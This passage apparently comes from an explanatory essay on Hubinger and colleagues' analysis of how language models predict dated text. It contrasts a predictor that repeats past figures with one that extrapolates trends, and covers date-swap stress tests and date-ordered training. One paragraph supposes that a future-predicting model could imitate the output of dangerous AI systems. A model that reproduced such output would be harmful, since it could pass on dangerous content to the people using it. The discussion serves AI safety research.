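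Their losses differ slightly. The trend predictor puts 1% of its probability on dates that never appear as genuine in the training text, which adds about 0.01 nats to its loss each time it predicts a document's date. With one such date per 1,000 tokens, its average loss is higher by 0.00001 nats per token, which is 1/200 of the gap between the two models that Liu and colleagues treated as having almost the same loss.

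| Observation | Past-style predictor | Trend predictor | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss on text up to 2025 | Lower by 0.00001 nats | Higher by 0.00001 nats | Not in practice |
| Figure for the 2023 bulletin | 28% | 28% | No |
| Same heading with each date from 2024 to 2030 | Stays at 36% after 2025 | Rises by four points a year | Yes |
| Genuine 2026 bulletin, if it reports 40% | Predicts 36% | Predicts 40% | Yes, and shows which is more accurate |

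Before release, the developer can run a contrastive stress test by changing only the date. The test shows which kind of predictor the developer has, but not what the 2030 bulletin will report.

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of their time mostly behaved like the past-style predictor. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the present even when asked for text from a future date. An earlier version often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, but it was inconsistent and could reject an article dated 2050 while accepting the same article dated 2100. They described the evidence as preliminary, and we can infer little from it about models released since.

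The difference affects both usefulness and safety. A user who asks the past-style predictor for a research report from 2050 will get an imitation of present work. The trend predictor might attempt a forecast, but the future it predicts could contain dangerous AI systems, whose output it would imitate. Asking for a very advanced report written today is also risky, because the model may infer that something strange produced it. Hubinger and colleagues did not take a position on which kind of prediction is safer.

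They suggest two changes to training that could make a model more likely to predict the future. Developers could train on text in date order, so that each step requires predicting later text from earlier text, or label every document with its true date and source. In the example, training in date order would penalise a predictor that repeats last year's figure. But the training would mostly cover short intervals, and the model might not extend what it learned to a gap of several years. Passing the 2026 test would leave the same doubt, since a predictor that has the rise stopping in 2027 would also pass.
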